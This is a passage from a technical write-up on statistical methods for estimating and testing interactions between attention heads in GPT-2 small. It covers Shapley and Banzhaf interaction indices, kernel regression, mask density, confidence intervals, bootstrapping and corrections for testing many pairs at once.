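Y ≈ β_0 + Σ β_A z_A + Σ β_AB z_A z_B

and the estimated interaction is −β_AB, because I measures drops. The weights on the masks determine which average over contexts the coefficients estimate.

If all masks have equal weight, the highest-order coefficients of the fitted model are Banzhaf interaction indices. Shapley-type indices usually use the Shapley kernel, which gives masks with t ablated components a total weight proportional to 1/[t(n − t)] and requires the fit to be exact for the intact and the fully ablated network. With 144 heads, 18% of the weight on the other masks is on those that ablate either one head or all but one.

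A regression with pair terms that uses this kernel gives what Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Shap, which differs from the Shapley interaction index. Its pair terms give more weight to medium-sized contexts. For heads, the intact model has a weight of 1/3,480 in Faith-Shap and 1/143 in the Shapley index. In the example of the 11 people, Faith-Shap gives a pair interaction of +0.09, while the Shapley index gives 0. Fumagalli and colleagues later found a regression that gives the Shapley interaction index, which they proved for pairs and checked numerically for higher orders. Software that reports "Shapley interactions" may compute either one.

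The number of coefficients is a problem for any version of the regression. With 144 heads, there are a constant, 144 single terms and 10,296 pairs, for a total of 10,441 coefficients. With fewer than 10,441 masks, the fit has no unique solution unless the researcher makes further assumptions. Measuring every pair directly in the intact model also takes 10,441 masks: one with nothing ablated, 144 with one head ablated and 10,296 with two. A regression on random masks therefore doesn't reduce the number of masks for a researcher who wants the intact-model interactions of all pairs. Including triples raises the number of coefficients to 497,785, and the standard calculation would involve a matrix of about two terabytes.

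### Variance and mask density

The variance is easy to derive when each component is ablated independently with probability ρ, the density. Let u_A = z_A − ρ, which has mean 0 and variance ρ(1 − ρ). Because the components are independent, the product of k such terms has variance [ρ(1 − ρ)]^k and is uncorrelated with the product for any other set. Each coefficient can then be estimated as if it were the only one in the regression. The variance of a regression coefficient is the noise variance divided by N times the variance of its predictor, which gives

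variance = σ² / (N [ρ(1 − ρ)]^k)

Here σ² is the variance the fitted model leaves unexplained. It includes variance from interactions of higher order than those in the model and, if every mask is run on a new prompt, from differences between prompts.

For pairs, the variance of the estimate is 16σ²/N at a density of ρ = 0.5 and about 123σ²/N at ρ = 0.1. It is higher at ρ = 0.1 because only 1% of masks ablate both members of a pair, compared with 25% at ρ = 0.5. For triples, the factors are 64 and 1,372. Sample reuse has the same factor for pairs at ρ = 0.5, but there it multiplies the mean squared metric, which is usually much larger than the unexplained variance σ².

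The formula assumes many more masks than coefficients. A rough correction is to replace N with N minus the number of coefficients. The table uses this correction for 144 heads, with σ = 0.5 at every density.

| Density ρ | Heads ablated on average | Chance that all 26 circuit heads are intact | Variance factor for pairs | Masks for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 | 1 in 67 million | 16 | 12,000 |
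| 0.2 | 29 | 0.3% | 39 | 14,300 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 6.5% | 123 | 22,800 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 26% | 443 | 54,800 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 77% | 10,200 | 1.03 million |

An ablation density of 0.5 minimizes the variance of the interaction estimate, but a model with half its heads ablated is unlikely to do the task at all, and almost no mask at that density leaves the IOI circuit intact. Once the logit difference has collapsed, ablating two more heads may change it very little, or in ways unrelated to how the model normally works. The regression then gives a precise estimate of the average interaction in models that no longer do the task. Sparser masks keep the model closer to normal but rarely ablate both heads in a pair, which makes the estimate noisier.

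The ablation density ρ also changes the quantity being estimated. The coefficient for a pair is its interaction averaged over contexts in which each other component is ablated with probability ρ. This average is the Banzhaf index only at ρ = 0.5, so estimates at 0.1 and 0.5 can differ even without noise. As ρ approaches zero, the average approaches the interaction in the intact model, but at such low densities measuring the pairs directly takes far less compute.

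Erramilli derives an error bound for single effects that accounts for two competing consequences of mask density. Denser masks can push the model further from its normal state, making its response less linear, and they also change how well the measurements separate one component from another. The bound doesn't determine which density is best for a given model, and Erramilli didn't measure how the error varies with density.

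One solution is to randomise fewer components. A researcher with 20 candidate heads can leave the other 124 intact and ablate the candidates with a density of 0.5. Each mask then ablates ten heads on average, and the regression has only 211 coefficients. With σ = 0.5, about 1,800 masks give a standard error of 0.05. The number of components is also below 30, where Thies and colleagues recommend their correction. But the average covers only ablations of those 20 heads, so a backup head outside the list is never ablated.

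### When only a few interactions matter

The regression needs so many masks because it has an interaction coefficient for every pair of components. If nearly all the coefficients are zero, a sparse method can find the nonzero ones from far fewer masks than there are coefficients.

Erramilli tested this on an artificial system with 64 components. It had 64 possible single effects and 2,016 possible pair interactions, but only four of these 2,080 terms were non-zero: two single effects, one interaction between components with no effect of their own, and one interaction imitating redundancy. To find them, Erramilli used orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the term that best matches what is still unexplained and then refits all the terms chosen so far.

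Erramilli required the fitted model to explain at least 95% of the variance on new masks and to find at least 99% of the interacting pairs. The model first met both conditions with 64 masks for a smaller intervention and 72 for a larger one. Measuring every pair separately would have taken 2,016 probes. Models without pair terms explained less than half the variance on new masks, even with 256 masks and little noise.

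With access to gradients, one ordinary gradient and 12 to 24 measurements of how the gradient changes along a chosen direction were enough. This result relies on the artificial system being exactly quadratic, so that its local curvature also gives the effect of a large intervention, which isn't guaranteed in a transformer.

A common rule of thumb for sparse methods is that the number of masks needed grows as s × log(p/s), where s is the number of non-zero terms and p is the number of possible terms. Here the formula gives 25, but nearly three times as many masks were needed. If the same ratio held for 144 heads with 100 non-zero terms, about 1,300 masks would be enough, instead of 10,441. This is a long extrapolation from one artificial system, and Erramilli offers the rule only as a rough guide.

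Noise affects the search for interacting pairs less than it affects the estimates of interaction size. Erramilli fixed the number of masks at 96, divided each response by the size of the intervention, and then added random noise. The table shows the largest noise standard deviation at which performance remained high.

| Intervention size | Finding the pairs and predicting new masks | Finding the pairs only |
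|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

These figures are in the artificial system's units, so they can't be read as logits. More noise is tolerable with the larger intervention partly because an interaction's share of the response grows with the size of the intervention. A study that only needs a shortlist of pairs can evidently use noisier measurements than one that reports interaction strengths, and it can then measure the shortlisted pairs directly.

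Sparse methods can also pick the wrong term. With few masks, two components may happen to be ablated in exactly the same masks, and their effects then can't be distinguished from the data. Erramilli created such a case by giving an irrelevant component the same ablation pattern as a relevant one. Testing the fitted model on independently drawn masks revealed the false term. Pairs are more prone to this problem than single components because there are many more pairs, and two pairs may still be indistinguishable when the masks separate all the single-component effects.

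The main uncertainty is whether interactions between real components are sparse. The 44 IOI head pairs used as pilot data above all had non-zero interactions, though some were very weak. Many tiny interactions can add up to a lot of noise. At a density of 0.5, an interaction of size I adds I²/16 to the variance of the metric. Ten thousand interactions of 0.01 would add a variance of 0.0625, which is a standard deviation of 0.25 logits. Running more prompts per mask doesn't reduce this part of the noise.

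## Confidence intervals for permutation and kernel estimates

An interaction averaged over contexts has sampling error from both the contexts and the prompts. For a single prompt and a fixed ablation method, the metric is a fixed number for each mask, so the only randomness is in which masks the researcher sampled.

### Permutation estimates

Each time a pair gets a new context, the permutation estimator records one value of I(A,B | C). If a pair has m such values with mean M and standard deviation s, the 95% normal interval is

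M ± 1.96 × s/√m

The m values are independent because each comes from a new random order. One order updates the estimates for many pairs, so their errors are correlated, but this doesn't affect the interval for any single pair.

The number of values differs from pair to pair. With 144 heads, 7,200 orders make each pair adjacent 100 times on average, but across all 10,296 pairs the count ranges from about 65 to 140. If s is the same for all pairs, the widest interval is nearly 50% wider than the narrowest. With only 720 orders, the average count is ten, so the multiplier should be 2.26 (from the t distribution) instead of 1.96. About five pairs would have fewer than two values, too few to compute a standard deviation.

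The researcher should also divide each pair's total by its actual count rather than the expected count. Suppose the interaction is 0.5, its standard deviation across contexts is 0.2, and the expected count is 100. Dividing by the actual count gives a standard error of about 0.02. Dividing by the expected count gives 0.054, because random variation in the count then changes the estimate.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks*, give this normal interval for Shapley interactions between random factors in a model of drug manufacturing. For factors A and B, they draw a random order and use every factor before A, except B, as the context, whether or not A and B are adjacent. This gives the right weights because, with B left out, A is equally likely to be in any of the n − 1 remaining positions.

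They also choose how many contexts each pair gets. After a pilot, they give the next context to the pair whose interval would shrink the most. This is the pair with the largest s/m^1.5, where s is its standard deviation and m is the number of contexts it already has. A pair with eight times another's standard deviation therefore gets about four times as many contexts. In a test with six factors, the method had lower error than equal allocation except on very small budgets, where the pilot's standard deviations were unreliable. They also changed how they estimated the metric in this test, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the allocation.

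Under this kind of allocation, a head pair whose early values happen to agree gets a small s and few further contexts, so its interval can stay too narrow. Setting a minimum number of contexts per pair limits this problem.

### The Hoeffding bound

The normal interval relies on m being large enough for the average to be approximately normal. Hoeffding's inequality needs no such approximation, only a known range for each value. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, uses it for single effects, and the argument is the same for interactions. If each value lies within a range r, the average of m independent values is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ when

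m ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose the metric is the probability of the right name, which lies between 0 and 1. A single effect then lies between −1 and 1. A pair interaction adds two probabilities and subtracts two, so it lies between −2 and 2. In general, the range for an interaction of order k has width r = 2^k, and the number of contexts needed quadruples with each order. The table is for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence.

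| Order | r | Contexts (Hoeffding) | Forward passes (Hoeffding) | Contexts (normal, largest possible s) | Contexts (normal, s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,950 | 5,900 | 1,540 | 62 |
| 2 | 4 | 11,800 | 47,200 | 6,150 | 62 |
| 3 | 8 | 47,200 | 378,000 | 24,600 | 62 |

Even when s is as large as the range allows, Hoeffding's inequality asks for only about 1.9 times as many contexts as the normal interval. Most of the difference arises because real interactions usually vary much less than their range allows. (Covering all 10,296 pairs of heads at once would multiply the Hoeffding figure by another 3.5.)

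The bound is harder to use with the logit difference, which has no fixed limits. The sample's smallest and largest values can't be used as the range, because masks the researcher never ran may give more extreme values. If the logit difference could vary by 15, a pair would need 225 times as many contexts as in the table.

The normal interval can fail when an interaction occurs in only a few contexts. In the artificial model with ten identical components, a pair interacts in only one of its 256 contexts. With the Banzhaf weights, a sample of 100 contexts misses that context 68% of the time, and the normal interval is then 0 ± 0, which excludes the true value of 0.012. The metric in that model ranges from 0 to 3, so the Hoeffding interval for the same sample is 0 ± 1.63, which contains the true value but is too wide to be informative.

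### Standard errors for the kernel estimator

A regression estimates all its coefficients together, so their errors form a covariance matrix. The diagonal holds the variance of each coefficient, and the other entries measure how the errors of two coefficients move together. Let x_i be the column of predictors for mask i: a 1 for the constant, then the z values of the components, then their products. Let e_i be the residual, the metric minus the fitted value. With equal weights, the textbook covariance is

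(average squared residual) × (Σ x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹

where ᵀ turns a column into a row. This treats the residuals as independent noise with the same variance for every mask.

On a single prompt, however, the residuals are mostly interactions of higher order than the regression includes. Each residual is fixed by the mask, so rerunning a mask adds no information. Because the masks are random, the residuals can still act as noise, but their size depends on which components the mask ablates. A triple interaction among A, B and C leaves a larger residual in some masks than in others, and the masks where it is largest may be the ones that most affect the estimated coefficient for the interaction between A and B.

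A robust covariance allows for this by using each mask's own squared residual:

(Σ x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹ × (Σ e_i² x_i x_iᵀ) × (Σ x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹

If the regression gives mask i a weight w_i, term i is multiplied by w_i in the outer sums and by w_i² in the middle sum. The 95% interval for a pair is its estimate ± 1.96 times the square root of the pair's diagonal entry.

The textbook and robust variance formulas agree in large samples when the mask density ρ is 0.5, but they can differ a lot for sparser masks. If all the unexplained variance comes from triples that contain both A and B, the robust variance is ((1 − 3v)/v)² times the textbook variance, where v = ρ(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.1 that is a factor of 66, so the textbook standard error is too small by a factor of eight. This happens because the 1% of masks that ablate both A and B largely determine the pair's coefficient and also have the largest residuals.

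Real residuals have many sources. If all 487,344 possible triples of heads contribute equally, the textbook standard error at ρ = 0.1 is only about 13% too small. If a tenth of the unexplained variance comes from triples containing both A and B, and the rest is unrelated to either, the true standard error is 2.7 times the textbook one. The second case may be more realistic for heads in the same circuit. The mask counts in the earlier table of densities use the textbook formula, so they may be too low for densities below 0.5.

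The robust formula needs a correction when there aren't many more masks than coefficients, because the regression then fits some of the noise and leaves residuals that are too small. With twice as many masks as coefficients, the uncorrected standard error is about 29% too small, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time. The usual correction divides each squared residual by 1 − h_i, where h_i = x_iᵀ(Σ x_j x_jᵀ)⁻¹x_i measures how much the fitted value for mask i depends on that mask's own measurement. For 20 heads, with 211 coefficients and 1,800 masks, the correction widens the intervals by only about 6%.

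### Covert and Lee's method for single effects

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) gives standard errors for KernelSHAP, the best-known kernel estimator, which estimates the Shapley values of single players. These standard errors are hard to derive because the same random masks determine both how often players occur together and the average metric when each player is present, and the estimate combines the two nonlinearly.

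The first solution is a new version of the estimator that calculates the co-occurrence probabilities exactly from the known mask distribution, so only the averages of the metric are random. The estimate is provably unbiased, and because it is a linear function of those averages, the central limit theorem gives its covariance directly.

However, this version is much noisier, and on four tabular datasets it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many masks as the original for the same accuracy. The paper recommends the original despite its less tractable theory, because its bias was negligible in the experiments. The difference in noise makes sense because if the metric were exactly additive, an ordinary regression would fit it perfectly from any sufficiently varied set of masks, while this version would still have sampling noise from the metric itself.

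To estimate the covariance for the original version, the researcher splits the n masks into batches of m, runs the regression on each batch, and multiplies the covariance of the batch estimates by m/n. This relies on the variance falling in proportion to 1/n, which was observed in experiments but not proved.

Covert and Lee stop sampling when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates. Because the variance falls as 1/n, they can also forecast how many masks this will take. Suppose a set of interactions ranges from −0.503 to +0.630, like the 44 IOI pairs. The gap is 1.133, so the target standard error is 0.0113. If the largest standard error is 0.04 after 2,000 masks, the forecast is 2,000 × (0.04/0.0113)², or about 25,000 masks. In their tests, the forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as masks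 accumulated.

A target tied to the gap isn't ideal for interactions, because one very large interaction would loosen the target for every other pair. A researcher who has already chosen the smallest interaction that matters can base the target standard error on that instead. Either rule is much safer than running masks until a confidence interval excludes zero, because checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

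### Pairing each mask with its complement

Covert and Lee also pair each mask with its complement, which ablates the components that the first mask leaves intact. This reduced the number of masks KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, depending on the dataset.

Pairing a mask with its complement works because any metric is a weighted sum of products of the +1/−1 codes. Switching to the complement flips every code, so products of an odd number of codes change sign, while products of an even number stay the same. When a researcher estimates single effects from the pair, the even-order terms cancel, including the pair interactions that KernelSHAP leaves out. The odd-order terms don't cancel, and the complement gives no new information about them.

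Pairing is therefore not guaranteed to help. Covert and Lee prove that it helps their unbiased version when the metric satisfies a certain condition. They also prove that a weaker condition holds for every metric, and interpret this as meaning that pairing lowers the variance of each Shapley value estimate. That interpretation is too strong, because when the metric is the product of three codes, each complement gives the same information as the first mask, and pairing doubles the variance for a given number of passes.

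For pair interactions, the roles of odd and even orders are reversed. Pairing removes the noise from triples but doubles the noise from order-4 interactions. Suppose the masks have a density of 0.5 and the regression leaves a variance of 0.20 from triples and 0.05 from order 4. Pairing then reduces the variance of a pair's estimate from 4/N to 1.6/N. If the two amounts were swapped, pairing would increase the variance to 6.4/N.

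The equivalent method for permutation estimates is to use each order both forwards and backwards. Reversing the order keeps an adjacent pair adjacent, but changes its context to all the other components that weren't in the original context. Jansma shows for single effects that reversal helps only if the values from the forward and backward orders are negatively correlated.

When calculating the standard error, the researcher should treat a mask and its complement, or an order and its reverse, as one observation. Treating them as independent makes the interval too wide if pairing reduces the variance of the estimate and too narrow if pairing increases it. Pairing masks with their complements also requires a symmetric mask distribution, in which both are equally likely. At a density of 0.1, a typical mask ablates 14 of the 144 heads and its complement ablates 130, so adding complements would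 change the interaction being estimated.

### What carries over to KernelSHAP-IQ

KernelSHAP-IQ, the regression that Fumagalli and colleagues developed for Shapley interactions, first estimates the single effects, then subtracts their contribution from the metric and fits the pair interactions to what is left. They warn that poor estimates at one stage harm the estimates at the next. A standard error from the second regression alone leaves out the uncertainty in the single effects, so even a robust standard error can be wrong.

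Batches avoid this problem if the researcher repeats both stages in every batch. The sampling error in the single effects then shows up in the spread of the pair estimates. KernelSHAP-IQ runs some of the smallest and largest masks exhaustively. Those masks have no sampling error, so they should be the same in every batch.

The number of coefficients limits the use of batches, because each batch needs more masks than coefficients. Fitting all pairs of 144 heads takes more than 10,000 masks per batch, or over 100,000 for ten batches. For 20 heads, ten batches of 1,000 are practical. The 1/n rule is slightly off at this batch size, because the variance of a regression falls roughly as 1/(n − number of coefficients). With 211 coefficients, ten batches of 1,000 give a standard error about 11% too large, and ten batches of 422 give one about 38% too large. Both errors are conservative, because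 they widen the intervals.

### Sampling prompts and masks together

A claim about a population of prompts needs an interval that covers both sources of noise. Suppose the researcher runs all four conditions for a pair on every combination of n prompts and m contexts. By the same reasoning as for templates and names, the variance of the average interaction is

σ²_prompt/n + σ²_context/m + σ²_rest/(n × m)

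If each prompt instead gets its own new context, N combinations give a variance of (σ²_prompt + σ²_context + σ²_rest)/N. The table uses variances of 0.25 for prompts, 0.04 for contexts and 0.09 for the rest.

| Prompts | Contexts | Combinations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.081 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 0.113 |
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 0.080 |
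| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 0.112 |
| 1,000 | 1,000, one per prompt | 1,000 | 0.019 |

With 100 prompts and 10 contexts, there are so few contexts that doubling them narrows the confidence interval more than doubling the prompts, even though the interaction varies more between prompts. With 20 prompts and 200 contexts, adding contexts makes almost no difference, but adding prompts helps. The researcher can compare σ²_prompt/n with σ²_context/m and increase the sample with the larger term.

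In the last row, only 1,000 combinations, with a new context for every prompt, give a far smaller standard error than any of the other designs. Reusing prompts and contexts is therefore wasteful when new ones are available. For explanations that cover a whole dataset, Covert and Lee similarly draw a new data point with every mask. They found that averaging over the dataset for each mask converged too slowly.

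A permutation estimate compares the four conditions within one prompt, but a kernel regression with a new prompt for every mask compares different prompts, whose metrics differ even under the same mask. Suppose the metric has a variance of 1 between prompts and an unexplained variance of 0.25 between masks. At a density of 0.5, the variance of a pair's estimate is 16 × 1.25/N, so 10,000 passes give a standard error of 0.045. Running ten masks on each prompt and giving every prompt its own constant in the regression removes the differences between prompts and lowers the standard error to about 0.021. The interval should also allow for interactions that vary between prompts. The researcher can do this in the middle sum of the robust formula by adding up e_i x_i over all the masks on a prompt before multiplying the total by its transpose.

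Resampling is simpler when the data are crossed. The crossed bootstrap for templates and names also works for prompts and masks. If prompts share templates, the researcher draws whole templates instead of single prompts. For permutation estimates, the researcher draws whole orders instead of single masks. The researcher must rerun every stage of the regression on each bootstrap sample.

If each prompt has its own masks, the researcher resamples prompts and keeps each prompt's masks with it. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018) resample whole permutations, together with all their model runs, when estimating the effects of single inputs.

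A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct masks, which can be too few for a regression. If 15,000 masks are used to fit all pairs of 144 heads, a bootstrap sample would contain about 9,500 distinct masks for 10,441 coefficients, so the fit would have no unique solution. The robust formula still works here, but the correction for small residuals becomes important.

### Bias that an interval doesn't include

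These intervals describe how much an estimate would vary across new samples of prompts and masks. They don't account for errors that would be the same in every sample.

One such error comes from stopping the regression at too low an order. In the artificial model with three identical components, the interaction between A and B is 0 when C is intact and 3 when C is ablated. A regression with only single and pair terms, fitted to masks at a density of 0.5, gives an interaction of 1.5. Adding the triple term gives 0 from the same data, which matches the intact model. The estimate of 1.5 is a correct average over contexts but is wrong for the intact model, and more masks would only narrow the interval around it. If there are enough masks, refitting with the next order included shows how much the pair terms depend on the order chosen.

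A fitted proxy model causes a similar problem. If ProxySHAP's decision trees never use two heads on the same path, refitting the trees to bootstrap samples may give an estimated interaction of zero every time. The interval then has zero width, even if the true interaction is not zero.

Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque use a kriging model, a proxy that estimates its own uncertainty between the points where it has data. They combine that uncertainty with the sampling error in one interval. Decision trees don't provide an equivalent estimate, but a researcher can fit the trees to some of the masks and calculate the correction only from the rest. The corrected estimate is then unbiased, and the usual standard error applies to the correction. However, the proxy is less accurate because fewer masks are available to fit the trees.

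### Distribution-free intervals for refitted models

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, developed intervals for interactions between the input features of a prediction model. They remove a feature by training a new model without it, and measure how much the prediction error increases. Their interaction for a pair is Δ_j + Δ_k − Δ_jk, where Δ is the increase in error, so it has the opposite sign to I(A,B). (Their general formula for higher orders gives the same sign as I when applied to a pair, which contradicts their pair formula.)

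The simpler version of iLOCO splits the data in half. The researcher trains four models on one half: one with all features, one without j, one without k and one without both. Each example in the other half gives one value of the interaction, and the interval is the mean of these values plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For ablations, this is the same calculation as averaging the per-prompt interactions D_i. The interval is "distribution-free" in that the data don't have to follow a particular distribution, but it still uses a normal approximation. The proof also requires independent examples and a limit on how extreme the values can be relative to their standard deviation. Prompts from a handful of templates would not be independent.

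The other version, iLOCO-MP, trains thousands of small models on random subsets of the examples and features, and averages those that didn't use a given example or feature. It avoids splitting the data but needs more assumptions. One is that the number of examples per small model grows more slowly than the square root of the total. In the simulations, each small model used a fixed 20% of the examples, which doesn't meet this condition because the number per model grows in proportion to the total.

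Little and colleagues checked coverage by building 90% intervals for a pair of non-interacting features in 50 simulated datasets, using three types of model. The split version reached at least 90% coverage once the sample was large enough, and iLOCO-MP covered the true value slightly more often than the intended 90%. With only 50 datasets, though, the observed coverage can easily fall anywhere between 82% and 98% when the true coverage is 90%.

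They call their method the first to provide inference for feature interactions, although Zhao and colleagues had published an interval the year before. One interval covers the error from randomly choosing test examples, and the other covers the error from randomly choosing contexts.

Retraining also makes iLOCO a different quantity from an ablation interaction. A model retrained without a feature can learn to rely on a correlated one, whereas an ablated network keeps its weights and can compensate only through components it already has. An iLOCO interval therefore doesn't transfer to ablations, even if a researcher treats attention heads as features. Neither the interval from the split version of iLOCO nor an ordinary ablation interval includes the variation between training runs.

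### Checking coverage on ten heads

The intervals above depend on approximations that may fail for a particular model. A researcher can test them on a problem small enough to solve exactly:

1. Choose ten heads and leave the other 134 intact. Run all 1,024 subsets of the ten on 200 prompts and store the results, which takes 204,800 forward passes.
2. Calculate the exact interaction for each of the 45 pairs from all 256 contexts, averaged over the 200 prompts.
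3. Draw a sample of prompts and masks from the stored results in the same way as in the main study, and calculate an interval for each pair.
4. Repeat step 3 2,000 times, which takes no new forward passes, and count how often each pair's interval contains its exact value.

Using 2,000 repetitions measures coverage to within about one percentage point if the true coverage is 95%, compared with six points for 50 repetitions. The 45 pairs share the same samples, so they aren't 45 independent tests.

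Exact tables of this kind already exist for other problems. Fumagalli and colleagues ran several models on every subset of 8 to 16 input features to measure the error of their estimates. Jansma ran a simplified climate model under all 16,384 combinations of 14 factors and compared the exact attributions with the estimates from 200 repetitions of the sampling. The same tables could be used to check the coverage of confidence intervals.

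In the artificial model with ten identical components, the interaction between two components is 3 in one-ninth of sampled contexts and 0 in the rest, so their Shapley interaction is the average, 0.33. Because only these two values occur, the coverage of the 95% normal interval can be calculated exactly.

| Contexts sampled | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 100 | 92% |

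With ten contexts, nearly all the misses come from samples in which the other eight components were never all ablated at once, so the interval is 0 ± 0. The t distribution doesn't help, because it only widens intervals with nonzero width.

When coverage is too low, the stored results also help find the cause. If the mean of the estimates differs from the exact value, the estimator is biased. If the mean is correct but the estimates' standard deviation is larger than their typical standard error, the standard errors are too small. If the mean and standard errors are both correct and most misses fall on one side, the estimates are probably too skewed for a normal interval.

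For the kernel estimator, the test should have about the same ratio of masks to coefficients as the main study. With ten heads, a regression up to pairs has 56 coefficients. If the main study will use 20,000 masks for 10,441 coefficients, the test should use about 107 masks. A test with 1,000 masks would probably give good results, but they would be weak evidence about the main study.

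## Testing thousands of pairs at once

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs. If none of GPT-2 small's pairs interacted, testing each one at the 5% level would still produce about 515 significant results. The strongest few would look convincing, because the largest of 10,000 noisy estimates typically lies about four standard errors from zero.

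Researchers can limit either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. Researchers should limit it when they want to make a claim such as "these three pairs interact", which is false if any of the three does not. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the pairs declared positive. Limiting this rate is enough for a shortlist for further experiments, where a few wrong entries do little harm.

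### Four ways to correct

All the usual corrections start from p-values. The p-value of a pair is the probability, if its true interaction were zero, of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed. An estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero has a p-value of 0.05. With m tests and a target error rate of α, the procedures are:

- **Bonferroni:** declare every pair with p ≤ α/m.
- **Holm:** sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2) and so on, and stop at the first one that fails.
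- **Benjamini–Hochberg:** sort the p-values and find the largest rank i whose p-value is at most iα/m. Declare that pair and all those ranked before it.
- **Benjamini–Yekutieli:** do the same, but first divide every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false positive. When m pairs are tested, each non-interacting pair has a probability of α/m of passing Bonferroni's threshold. There are at most m such pairs, so the family-wise error rate is at most α. Holm gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer pairs than Bonferroni.

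The other two control the false discovery rate. If a researcher declares i pairs using a threshold of iα/m, chance alone should put at most m × iα/m = iα pairs below that threshold, which is a share α of those declared. (This is only the intuition, since i itself depends on the data.)

The table applies all four to ten invented p-values with α = 0.05. The four p-values not shown are 0.20, 0.38, 0.61 and 0.85.

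| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
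| **Pairs declared** | 6 without correction | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Benjamini–Hochberg includes the fourth pair even though 0.0210 is above its own threshold of 0.0200, because the fifth pair passes.

Interpretability papers have begun to use these corrections, but for far fewer tests. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 18 tests, one for each of three kinds of intervention on six language models, and 14 remain significant. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which studies models trained on gene activity, applies it to 95 tests, and 63 remain significant.

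A strict threshold also requires more accurate p-values. For 10,296 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is p ≤ 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, or 4.57 standard errors, and a normal approximation that works at 1.96 can be inaccurate at 4.57. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and the per-prompt interactions D_i have a skewness of 2, like an exponential distribution. The false positive rate would be almost exactly the nominal rate at 1.96 standard errors but roughly four times the nominal rate at 4.57, according to a standard approximation for the tails of a t statistic.

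A test that uses B random draws can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the average effect of five selected GPT-2 small heads with 1,000 draws of control heads and reports p = 0.001, the smallest value that 1,000 draws allow. That is low enough for a single claim about the five heads, but passing Bonferroni's threshold for 10,296 pairs would take about 206,000 draws.

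### Correction is cheap, but enumeration is expensive

The next table uses the earlier example, in which the D_i have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the study needs 80% power to detect an interaction of 0.05. It applies a Bonferroni correction and assumes the same standard deviation for triples.

| What the researcher tests | Tests | Conditions | Threshold in standard errors | Prompts | Forward passes |
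|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 4 | 1.96 | 785 | 3,140 |
| All pairs of 20 heads | 190 | 211 | 3.65 | 2,020 | 426,000 |
| All pairs of 144 heads | 10,296 | 10,441 | 4.57 | 2,930 | 31 million |
| All pairs of 1,024 heads | 523,776 | 524,801 | 5.34 | 3,820 | 2.0 billion |
| All triples of 144 heads | 487,344 | 497,785 | 5.32 | 3,800 | 1.9 billion |

Testing all pairs of 144 heads instead of one pair takes 3.7 times as many prompts and 2,610 times as many conditions. The number of conditions grows with the square of the number of components, while the threshold grows about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of tests. Going from 144 heads to 1,024 multiplies the conditions by 50 and the prompts by 1.3. Skipping the correction would save little computation compared with leaving out most of the pairs.

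A more lenient correction reduces the number of prompts needed by even less. If a study of the 10,296 pairs declares 1,000 of them significant, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 2.82 standard errors and the study needs about 1,340 prompts, compared with 2,930 under Bonferroni. Benjamini–Yekutieli divides the p-value thresholds by 9.8 for this many pairs, which raises the figures to 3.48 standard errors and 1,870 prompts. It is stricter than Bonferroni if it finds fewer than ten pairs. Holm hardly differs from Bonferroni here, because its threshold falls only from 4.57 to 4.42 standard errors even after 5,148 pairs have passed.

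### Estimates that share forward passes

The 10,296 estimates aren't independent, because they reuse the same runs of the intact model and of the models with one head ablated. Suppose the researcher runs every condition on new prompts, so that each condition's average has an independent error with variance v. The estimate

I(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A and B) − Y(∅)

then has variance 4v. The estimate for A and C uses two of the same averages, Y(A) and Y(∅), with the same signs. Their covariance is 2v, so the correlation is 2v/4v = 0.5. The estimate for C and D shares only Y(∅) with the estimate for A and B, which gives a correlation of v/4v = 0.25. Each pair of heads has a correlation of 0.5 with 284 other pairs and of 0.25 with the remaining 10,011.

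A paired design has the same correlations if all conditions are equally correlated across prompts, because the common part cancels and the remaining noise is again independent.

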